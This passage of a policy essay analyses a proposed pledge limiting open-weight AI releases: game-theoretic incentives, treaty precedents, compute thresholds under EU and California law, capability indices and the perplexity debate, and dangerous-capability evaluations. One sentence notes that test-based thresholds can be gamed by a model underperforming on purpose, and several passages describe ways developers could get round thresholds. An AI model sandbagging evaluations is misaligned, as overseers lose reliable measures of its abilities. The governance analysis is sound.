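v = r(1 − c)/2 − a(1 − r + s − c)

So v falls as performance rises, which matches the habit OpenAI and Google have of publishing their weaker models. With r = s = 0.5 and c = 0.1, opening pays only while a is below 0.25. Z.ai's complaint about foreign customers amounts to a low s. Cut s to 0.1 and opening pays until a reaches 0.45. (The original game also allows partial openness and lets the two companies bargain over s, and it has no rival builders, so it cannot represent Baidu's case.)

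If this is roughly right, the leading American developers would mostly keep their models closed even without a pledge, and the companies that would lose the most by joining are strong developers whose paid services foreigners distrust. Moonshot fits that description. In October its Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's index, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. The day Moonshot began selling access to the model, it promised to publish the weights within 12 days.

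### The open-weights letter of July 2026

On 24 July 2026, four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, 25 companies signed a public letter defending open weights. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) noted that none of them sold access to a closed frontier model, and that the model developers among them, including Meta and Mistral, already published weights. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) gives the full text and lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic is not on the list. Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba are also absent, which is unsurprising because the letter is about American leadership.

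How a company makes money helps predict its position, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. Nvidia sells chips, so it gains from every additional model that somebody runs, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that only they hold. OpenAI is an exception to this pattern, because it signed the letter within days. On 22 July, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI and Anthropic as sharing a position against researchers, startups and advocates of open models. Either OpenAI's view was more mixed than that, or signing was easy because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing anything.

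The signatories' economic arguments are compatible with a threshold. They want organisations to run cheap, specialised models for most work and keep frontier models for "genuine frontier problems", and sub-frontier releases would supply the cheap models. Their security argument counts against a threshold. They say defenders need models comparable to those attackers use, which is a reason to publish the strongest models too, at least if attackers already have them.

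Mistral and Meta signed although the rumoured ban on Chinese models would not have affected their releases. This suggests that companies worry about precedent, though it is weak evidence about a voluntary pledge. A trailing developer may accept today's threshold but fear that the leaders will lower it later, which would raise the developer's p even if its models did not change. Requiring each member's consent before lowering its threshold would address this fear with little downside.

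A few days later, Anthropic explained why it had not signed. In *Our position on open-weights models*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and denied ever having sought a ban. He disagreed with the signatories about defence, arguing that a capable model might let someone quickly weaponise a pandemic virus with widely available materials, while vaccines and treatments would take years even in the best case. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and welcomed industry proposals to fully exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and academia.

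A law with a free tier would appeal to small companies for the same reason a tiered pledge does, and it would have the same political weakness. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, sees scrutiny of open models as a possible route to regulatory capture, in which safety rules protect the largest companies from competitors. A tiered pledge is more open to this charge than mandatory testing, because testing would cost Anthropic money and the pledge would cost it nothing. Moonshot could reasonably see an invitation from Anthropic to sign as a competitor asking it to give up its main advantage.

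### Can a signature be cheap and still matter?

In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argued that states usually obey treaties largely because most treaties require little that the states would not have done anyway. They were answering scholars who had concluded from this compliance that enforcement was unimportant. They proposed judging an agreement by its depth, meaning how far it moves its members from what they would have done without it, and argued that deeper agreements need stronger punishments.

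By that standard E's signature has no depth. E could not pass 85 this year or next, so its promise changes nothing unless E is sold or suddenly acquires a great many chips. D's signature has a 60% chance of stopping a release next year, which is also why it has an expected cost of 3.24. A signature can achieve something only if it might cost the signer something, so supporters of a tiered pledge should stop describing the free tier as free. They would do better to argue that D's expected cost is small relative to what its signature helps preserve, which is restraint for which A, B and C pay 30 a year.

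When D passes the threshold, its cost rises from 3.24 in expectation to at least 6 in that year and in each later year. D then has the most reason to quit, and if it can quit freely, its original promise was worth very little. A one-year notice period would make the first 6 unavoidable. A deposit that D forfeits by publishing would have the same effect if it were larger than the gain from leaving.

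In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied treaties that survive without an outside enforcer because no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. He found that large treaties are stable only when cooperation achieves little more than each country would achieve alone. In one version of his model, a stable treaty has at most three members. A capability or compute threshold helps with this problem by reducing the number of developers that must make a sacrifice at any one time.

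Unlike pollution cuts, restraint on weights does not add up across members, so a single departure does more damage. Suppose A, B and C each value the joint delay at 11. Together they gain 33 and give up 30, but B gives up 12 to gain 11, so it leaves. Once B has published a model that scores 92, C achieves nothing by withholding one that scores 90, and A's restraint only keeps public capability eight points lower than it would otherwise be. A and C will probably leave too, so a pledge can fail because one member would lose by staying, even when the group as a whole would gain.

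Payments between members could prevent this. A gains 1 from the pledge and C gains 3, so they could give B slightly more than 1 and all three would still gain. The payment could also be computing time, free safety evaluations or early access to a closed model for security work, if B valued them enough.

### Developers that expect to catch up

How much a trailing developer expects to give up by joining depends on how likely it thinks it is to catch up. Chinese companies often speak modestly about their chances. The podcast Cognitive Revolution's *China's AI Upstarts* says they see themselves as upstarts trying to keep pace, content with a meaningful niche. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May that China had only five percent of American computing power and was two years behind, according to Cheung and Wang. A founder who believed that would think their company unlikely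 ever to pass a threshold set near the closed frontier.

Relying on such statements would be unwise. In public tests, the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, and a developer's position can change with one release. Willison quotes results from a test by Anthropic's security researchers in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 took full control of a target program in 4% of trials, against 6% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. GLM-5.2, from June, had never succeeded, so in about three months Z.ai came close to the spring's leading closed models on this test.

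An ambitious company will rate its own chance of success higher than outsiders do. If D's managers think they have a 95% chance of passing 85 next year, they expect to lose 5.13 that year, compared with 5.4 under a full ban, so the free tier is almost worthless to them after the first year. D's investors may care even more, since a startup's value lies largely in the possibility that it will lead.

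The best reply is to seek signatures early, because companies that do not know where they will stand are easier to recruit than companies that have already won. D has a 40% chance of benefiting from the leaders' restraint without giving anything up itself. The threshold should also be clear before anyone signs, since a vague one would leave companies unsure about the rule as well as their own position. A relative threshold would lower D's expected cost further, but it would restrict less.

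### The burden on the leading open-weight developers

A, B and C give up the value of their best open release, and they may also lose some users to a rival just below the threshold. Switching is easy when the models are close. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which can run on a good laptop, scored 52 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. If nobody may publish above 85, several developers will offer models at about 85, and customers will choose on price, licence and support. That favours Alibaba, which has a cloud to sell, over a company like Z.ai, which has said that its model has to be what attracts customers.

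Restricted developers can still sell their strongest models through an API, which is most of what OpenAI and Google already do. This is a poor substitute for Moonshot and Z.ai abroad, where many customers refuse to buy access to their APIs. A better option would be to license the weights to a few hosting companies that foreign customers trust. Moonshot already requires a separate agreement from the larger hosts of Kimi K3, and seven providers were offering the model through the marketplace OpenRouter when its weights appeared, most at Moonshot's own price. A pledge could permit such contracts for models above the threshold, but it would have to include security requirements, because each additional host is another place from which someone could steal the weights.

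The burden of a pledge that only delays publication depends on how long models stay useful. Developers already accept short delays, which are a small burden. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3 for 11 days before releasing its weights, and in November Z.ai launched GLM-5.4 while holding the weights back for "necessary safety hardening". A one-year delay would be a much larger burden. Moonshot replaced K3 with K3.1 Pro after only 14 weeks, so after a year a developer would be releasing a model it had stopped promoting, and v would be close to zero.

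### Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol

The best-known treaty with an exemption for low users is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, chiefly chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Under Article 5, a developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled substances per person each year could delay compliance by ten years, provided it stayed under that limit during the delay. Poor countries had done little to cause the problem and wanted refrigerators, so few would have joined a treaty that restricted them immediately.

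This resembles a free tier that ends when a member crosses a line, but the exemption did not bring in the countries that mattered most. China and India could have used Article 5 from the start but stayed out. With about 1.9 billion people between them, they could have consumed 570,000 tonnes a year, roughly half of what the whole world used in 1986, without exceeding 0.3 kilograms per person. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties agreed in London in 1990 to set up a fund that would pay developing countries' costs of switching to other chemicals. The protocol also gave countries a reason to join by barring members from importing controlled substances from non-members.

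This evidence suggests that a free tier makes joining acceptable to countries with little at stake, but that large future producers also want compensation. DeepSeek and Moonshot are in a position more like that of China and India than that of the small states that signed early. There is no fund to compensate them and no equivalent of the trade ban. Closed developers are the obvious source of money, since the pledge would burden them least and would remove some of their strongest competition.

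The protocol also had a rule to deal with countries waiting for others to go first. It took effect only once at least 11 states, together accounting for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption, had ratified it. AI developers could copy this by agreeing that nobody's restraint begins until every company above, say, 70 on the agreed index has signed. In the worked example that would include D, so the leaders would hold back only if D signed. D would have a direct reason to sign, because if it refused, it would not gain users from their restraint. The rule would also give D bargaining power, which it might use to hold out for a larger payment.

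The analogy is weaker for the exemption period. A country that used more CFCs during its grace period added to the global damage, and China became the world's largest producer in the 1990s before phasing them out by 2010. A developer in the free tier adds nothing to the strongest publicly available capability as long as it stays below the threshold. However, the ozone layer could recover once CFC production stopped, whereas publishing even one set of weights above the threshold is permanent. A developer leaving the free tier would therefore have to comply from its first restricted model, without ten years to adjust.

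## Thresholds set in training compute

A developer that must comply from its first restricted model needs to know in advance which model that will be. It can tell from the training compute it plans to use, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

### How to count it

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two methods. One starts from the hardware:

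C = N × L × H × U

Training compute can be estimated as N × L × H × U, where N is the number of chips, L is the time they run in seconds, H is each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U is the average share of that peak the chips reach. The Commission's example uses Nvidia's H100 chip, with a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation. At those values, 10,000 H100s running for 30 days perform 10,000 × 2,592,000 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. They would pass 10^25 on the 24th day and need nearly eight months to reach 10^26.

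The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

This formula is for dense models, which use all their parameters on every token. Most large open models are mixtures of experts, which use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, so P should be the number of active parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active. Alibaba trained the Qwen3 family on about 36 trillion tokens, which gives 6 × 22 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as Epoch AI's estimate. Using all 235 billion parameters would give 5.1 × 10^25 FLOP. A pledge with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would therefore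 have to state which parameter count to use, because the choice would decide whether Alibaba could publish the model.

The Commission accepts any method of estimating training compute that is accurate to within 30%. It counts every operation equally, whatever its numerical precision, so training at lower precision does not reduce a developer's total.

### Why it suits a pledge

Unlike test scores, training compute does not change when questions leak, and a developer cannot lower it by making a model underperform. It is also easy to calculate, which matters to a small company deciding whether to join. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total before the main training run begins, since they have to reserve the chips by then. A member of a pledge could do the same and design its next model to stay below the threshold.

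An auditor can check a model's total training compute without running the model, by estimating it from chip logs and again from the size of the model and its dataset. If the two estimates differ widely, the auditor can ask the developer to explain why. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of treaty proposals, cite the further advantage that compute is "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable" because it comes from physical chips with a concentrated supply chain.

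The check is much weaker without the developer's records. When a company discloses too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores. On models whose true compute Epoch knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For Qwen-2.5 72B, the estimate was 1.5 × 10^25 and the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, so an outsider relying on the estimate would have wrongly concluded that Alibaba had crossed a threshold of 10^25. Members of a pledge with a compute threshold therefore need to show their training records to somebody, though not necessarily to the public.

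### The figures in use

Governments and treaty drafters have already picked several numbers, and a pledge would be tempted to borrow one.

| Figure | Where it appears | Effect above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Draft treaty by researchers at MIRI | Training needs approval and monitoring | Proposal, November 2025 |
| 10^24 FLOP | The same draft treaty | Training is prohibited | Proposal, November 2025 |
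| 10^25 FLOP | EU AI Act | Extra safety duties, and open-source models lose their exemptions | Applies since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| 10^26 FLOP | California's SB 53 | Developers must publish safety information and report serious incidents | Took effect in January 2026 |

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which makes it a general-purpose model with systemic risk. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against attackers.

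Under the EU AI Act, a provider that releases a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP under a free and open-source licence does not have to maintain technical documentation for regulators, supply information to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. It loses these exemptions above 10^25 FLOP. In both cases it must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Some open-weight models, probably including Moonshot's Kimi K3, would not qualify for the exemptions at any level of training compute, because the Commission excludes licences that require separate commercial agreements.

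These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can now evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). A 2026 amendment postponed the deadlines for high-risk AI systems, but enforcement of the rules that already applied still began that August (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025).

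France and Germany have pushed to raise the EU's compute threshold for "systemic" AI models to ease the burden on local companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025). An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but by April the Commission had not committed to a change.

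California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning by its developer. The developer must publish a transparency report before deploying such a model and report critical safety incidents to the state. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

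Some of the lowest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns for a halt to the development of superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that a coalition led by the United States and China ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor it from 10^22. They argue that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, and that setting the limit too high could be disastrous. They also expect models trained with 10^24 FLOP to be considerably better by the time any treaty takes effect. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist. Scholefield and colleagues review other treaty proposals, which start regulating at thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP.

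None of these rules specifically restricts the publication of weights. In Europe and California, a developer above the threshold may still publish if it meets its duties, while the MIRI draft would prevent the model from being built. Using one of these thresholds in a release pledge would give it an effect it was not designed to have.

### Which open models fall on which side

Epoch AI estimates that three open-weight models from mid-2024 used more than 10^25 FLOP: Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10^25), Mistral Large 2 (2.1 × 10^25) and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B (1.8 × 10^25). Its estimates for newer models are lower.

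| Open-weight model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 149.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 140.6 |
| Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | July 2025 | 4.8 × 10^24 | 145.0 |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 143.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146.6 |

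A pledge with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have blocked the open-weight release of the three older models and allowed that of all six newer, much stronger ones. At 10^26 it would have allowed all nine, and at 10^24 none. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is so close to 10^25 that, within the Commission's 30% margin of error, it could be on either side of the threshold.

The models also rank differently by compute than by ability. DeepSeek-V3.2 used the least compute of the six but has the third-highest score, six points above gpt-oss-120b.

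A compute threshold fits poorly with a pledge that is supposed to demand little of trailing developers. Mistral was above the threshold in 2024 with a model that was not the best in the world, while DeepSeek stayed under it with one of the strongest open models of spring 2026. Chinese developers have fewer chips and have learned to use them efficiently. In a single year, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI. A compute threshold would therefore restrict developers with plenty of chips, such as Meta and Amazon, sooner than equally capable Chinese rivals. Chinese companies could sign easily, but mainly because the pledge would require little of them.

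Epoch's table has no compute figure for Kimi K2.6 or GLM-5.2, and the strongest open models of late 2026 are newer still. For some of these, the parameter count gives a hint of the training compute. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice as many as DeepSeek-V4. If Moonshot trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as Alibaba did with Qwen3, its training compute passed 10^25 FLOP as long as more than 46 billion parameters, or 1.7% of the total, are active at once. Kimi K3 therefore probably passed 10^25 FLOP, though Moonshot may have used fewer tokens.

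### How fast a compute threshold erodes

Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less compute. Better architectures, better data and better training methods all contribute. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, the time until a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can match one that needs 10^26 today is

t = log(10) / log(r)

Scher and colleagues use a threefold annual fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, which means a tenfold fall takes log(10) / log(3) ≈ 2.1 years. If a pledge forbade members to publish models trained with more than 10^26 operations today, then in about two years they could publish equally capable models trained with about a tenth of that compute. This is drift, meaning that what the threshold restricts changes without anyone deciding to change it. To keep restricting the same capability, members would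 have to lower the threshold to 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two.

The threefold rate comes from a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues of language models released between 2012 and 2023. They found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. They measured performance by how well models predict text, so the rate leaves out most of the recent gains from training done after pretraining.

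Newer models suggest a faster fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, a score of 150.0 on its capabilities index and estimates that its training took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released 260 days later, scored 149.7 with 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about a seventh as much. At that rate, the compute needed would fall about fifteenfold in a year.

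| Annual fall in compute needed | Basis | Time for 10^25 to match today's 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | Ho and colleagues, slow end | 3.9 years |
| 3-fold | Ho and colleagues, central figure (rounded) | 2.1 years |
| 5.3-fold | Ho and colleagues, fast end | 1.4 years |
| 15-fold | GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 months |

The last row probably overstates the rate of decline. Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and if the true figure were half as large, the fall would be 5.6-fold a year and t would be 16 months. The row also compares models from two companies, and DeepSeek may already have been more efficient than OpenAI when GPT-5 came out. Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with gpt-oss-120b, which has a similar score and came out less than six months later, would imply a fall of more than seventyfold a year, which is not a believable trend. Even so, a developer would be taking a large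 risk if it assumed that the threshold in its pledge would not need review for three or four years.

Algorithmic progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut compute needs by a factor of 7.2 by itself, which equals 1.8 years of progress at the threefold rate. Scher and colleagues worry that such jumps could come with little warning. Their draft therefore restricts research into better algorithms as well as large training runs, which is far more than a pledge about publishing weights could require.

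The number of models above any fixed threshold rises as developers buy more chips. The first model Epoch AI estimated at over 10^26 FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. On current trends, Epoch AI expects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models could soon pass the EU's threshold of 10^25. Members of a pledge would therefore face demands to raise their threshold because it restricts too many companies, even though the compute needed for a given capability is falling, which is a reason to lower it. Under Article 51, the Commission must keep its threshold in line with the "state of the art", which favours raising it. That is reasonable if the aim is to single out the few most advanced models, but it does not help a pledge meant to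 keep a particular dangerous ability off the internet.

### What the count leaves out

An estimate from parameters and dataset size usually covers only pretraining, the first stage, in which the model learns to predict text. It can omit a lot of compute, because reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a training program strengthens whatever worked, has become a large part of training. Writing the attempts can take more compute than training on them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter per token, and training takes about six. If a model writes 100 solutions of equal length and the developer trains it on the best ten, the writing takes 200 units of compute and the training takes 60. Counting only the training passes would include 23% of the total.

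In this example, the EU's rules count all 100 solutions, including those the developer discards. They exclude reward models, the separate models that score the solutions. They also exclude the operations used to generate publicly available synthetic data, because it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. A developer could therefore generate an enormous training set, publish it, and train on it without counting the operations used to generate it.

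Distillation is a bigger gap, because the Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher model. DeepSeek openly distilled its R1 model by fine-tuning six smaller models, four from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Meta's Llama, on step-by-step reasoning generated with R1. Distillation also happens between companies. According to Counterpoint Research, a market research firm, the American company Thinking Machines began the post-training of its open model Inkling with synthetic data from Kimi K2.5. Training Kimi K2.5 took an estimated 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, none of which counts towards Inkling under the EU's rules.

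The rules also leave out experiments that only taught the developer's staff something. These use a lot of compute, as the title of Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* indicates. Leaving them out is defensible because downloading a model does not give users the company's knowledge, and counting the experiments would penalise a company for trying several approaches.

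Compute used when a model is run is the hardest kind to include in a threshold. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and the same weights perform better when given more time. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation per answer, scores 161.3 on the Epoch index against 158.6 for the ordinary GPT-5.5. The difference is within the uncertainty of the two scores, but long tasks with many attempts may benefit more. A company that sells access can limit how long its model works on a request. Once the weights are public, the limit depends only on how much hardware the user can afford, so no figure fixed before release can account for it.

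### Counting every stage, or using compute to choose what to test

A pledge could count more of the compute behind a model toward its threshold. EU law already counts pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data, and California's law includes later reinforcement learning. A pledge could also count the compute a member used to generate public datasets and, if the member trained the teacher model too, the teacher's training compute. A teacher from another company is harder to count because its developer may never have disclosed the total. Even within one company, adding the teacher's full compute would put many harmless student models over the threshold, and any smaller share would be arbitrary. Scholefield and colleagues also discuss thresholds that combine compute with training data quality or model design, but there is no agreed way to quantify either.

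The more promising reply is to use compute only to decide which models to test. Scholefield and colleagues call this an "initial filter". A model below the threshold could be published without testing, while capability tests would decide whether a member may publish a model above it. EU law works partly like this. A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations can present evidence, such as benchmark results, that the model does not match the most advanced ones. It cannot use its safeguards to argue that the model should leave the systemic-risk category. Mistral could have used a similar clause in a pledge to publish Mistral Large 2.

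A compute figure used to decide which models get tested should be much lower than one used as a final threshold. If it is too low, a member runs an unnecessary test, but if it is too high, a dangerous model may go online permanently without anyone having tested it. A filter at 10^25 would have let DeepSeek-V4-Pro through without a test, whereas one at 10^24 would have caught all nine models above. The lower filter would also require developers like Mistral and Nvidia to test models that are plainly behind, so the pledge would need to make those tests cheap or pay for them.

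A filter at 10^24 FLOP would also become less effective over time. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, models just below the filter would match today's 10^25 models in about two years, so members would need a procedure for lowering it. They could also copy the EU's power of designation, which lets the Commission place a model in the stricter class based on its capabilities or impact, whatever its compute. Under a pledge, the evaluator would need the power to require testing of a suspiciously strong small model before its developer published the weights.

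## Thresholds set by tests of capability

Members of a pledge that relies on tests have to agree on what to measure. They could set the threshold on overall capability, or on particular dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. Under the second design, a member could publish a model that beats every other at mathematics and office work, as long as it is weak enough at the listed abilities. Moonshot, which has the strongest open model, would probably prefer that design. Mistral might prefer the first, because it could show with cheap public benchmarks that its models are below the threshold, without running a bioweapons test.

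### Overall capability

An index like Epoch AI's ECI starts from ordinary benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with checkable answers. A plain average of the scores would mislead, because 60% on a hard test means more than 60% on an easy one and few models take every test. Evaluators can instead assume that each model has one ability, C, and each benchmark one difficulty, D, and that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

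Here a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The evaluators find the values that best fit all the available scores, and the fitted C is the model's score on the index. When C equals D, the model should get half the tasks right.

How much capability a point on such an index represents depends on the formula. *General capability and capabilities generally*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 need not be the same gain as going from 115 to 130. This hardly matters for a fixed threshold, since members only need to know which side of it a model is on. It would matter if a pledge let members exceed a reference model's score by up to five points.

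Saturated benchmarks are a bigger problem. On a benchmark with a = 0.1 and a difficulty of 120, a model of ability 150 should score 95.3% and a model of ability 155 should score 97.1%, a gap that a few badly worded questions could hide. On a benchmark with the same a and a difficulty of 150, the two models should score 50% and 62%. Amazon's December comparison has this problem, since its test of professional work barely separates models that are far apart on Terminal-Bench Science. Evaluators therefore have to keep adding harder benchmarks, and each addition shifts the scores of older models a little. A pledge should name the version of the index it uses, because otherwise a model that a member has already published could move above the threshold.

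Task length, which METR measures, is the other common choice. Testers time skilled people on each task, fit a curve of the model's success rate against those times, and read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%. A pledge not to publish models that can do a day's work would be easier to explain to a legislature than a threshold of 155 points. But skilled people have to complete the long tasks too, and once a model succeeds at most of the longest ones, testers can no longer find the 50% point.

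### The exchange over perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare models by perplexity, a simpler measure based on how well a model predicts text. He wanted them to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. A week later, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards before each step, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). These proposals concerned the pace of developing new models, not the release of weights, but the objections to them apply to any pledge that relies on a single score.

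Perplexity comes from the loss, which is

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

where N is the number of tokens in a test text and p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better for both. OpenAI measures its models on its own unpublished code, before reinforcement learning. Its loss was about 0.99 at GPT-3.5, and its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Put as a (geometric) average, the probability the model gave to the right token rose from 37% to 47%.

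Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70. He does not know what they will be and says "we may not be testing for them today". This uncertainty is the best argument for an overall threshold of any kind, because a list of dangerous abilities covers only the dangers its drafters thought of.

Models could quickly reach a limit stated in pretraining loss. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of OpenAI's figures, Cotra and Denain (2026) estimated that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the earlier rate and under five months at the later one.

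Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but pointed out that pretraining loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026) collects his examples, which show OpenAI's loss figures alongside Anthropic's internal capability index.

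| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A pledge against publishing any model with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is 12 points stronger. Kaplan also warned that developers bound by a loss threshold would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous.

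His other objection was that a developer can change the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. Token size alone can change it. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 1,350 on a text of 1,000 words. If the first splits the text into 1,500 tokens, its loss is 0.90 per token. If the second splits it into 2,000, its loss is 0.675 per token, so it looks far stronger and might be over the limit. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) made this point about OpenAI and Anthropic, because Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Measuring loss per character on a shared secret text would fix this problem, but not the others.

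A model that predicts better can also get fewer answers right. For example, a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 60% on each of ten yes-or-no questions gets all ten right, with an average loss of 0.51. A model that gives the correct answer 95% on nine questions and 20% on the tenth gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.21. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows more generally that perplexity can favour a more confident model over a more accurate one.

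The most useful estimate for open models comes from Ivanov's LessWrong post of 30 November, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Ivanov found that the ECI scores of open reasoning models with the same base-model perplexity rose 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a range of 35% to 75%. If the open frontier gains ten points a year, models at a perplexity threshold would still gain about five. The capability of models at the threshold would therefore rise over time, as it does with a compute threshold. Ivanov doubts that the figure would transfer to closed models, but a release pledge is about open ones.

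### Specific dangerous abilities

Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities through automated assessments, expert red-teaming and human uplift trials (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). An automated assessment is a benchmark on a dangerous subject. In red-teaming, specialists spend days trying to get the model to do harm. In an uplift trial, two groups attempt the same task, one with the model and one with only ordinary tools, and evaluators compare how far they get. Uplift trials come closest to measuring the risk a pledge is meant to limit, but they are slow and need many people.

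Cyberattack ability is the easiest to test automatically, because an exploit either works or doesn't. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes Moonshot's test, in which the model receives the source code and compiled version of a program with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint. It has to make the program run code of its choosing with the usual defences switched on. The targets include the Linux kernel.

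Nobody can run the equivalent test for biological weapons, so evaluators use harmless laboratory work as a stand-in. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI asked specialists with doctorates to write down procedures they had used that were not online, and to describe what would happen if someone got one step wrong. The test has three questions on each of 52 procedures, and the model has to find the error. Twelve other specialists answered one question per procedure as a human baseline. A model that does well can supply practical details that a novice would lack, though it may still be unable to guide a novice through the whole job.

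Testing a model's ability to manipulate people requires human subjects. Testers can record people's opinions, let some of them talk to the model and others to a person or to nobody, and ask again afterwards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second International AI Safety Report that AI-written content can match human-written content at changing opinions in such experiments. It is less clear what a threshold should be, since legal persuasion is common in advertising and politics.

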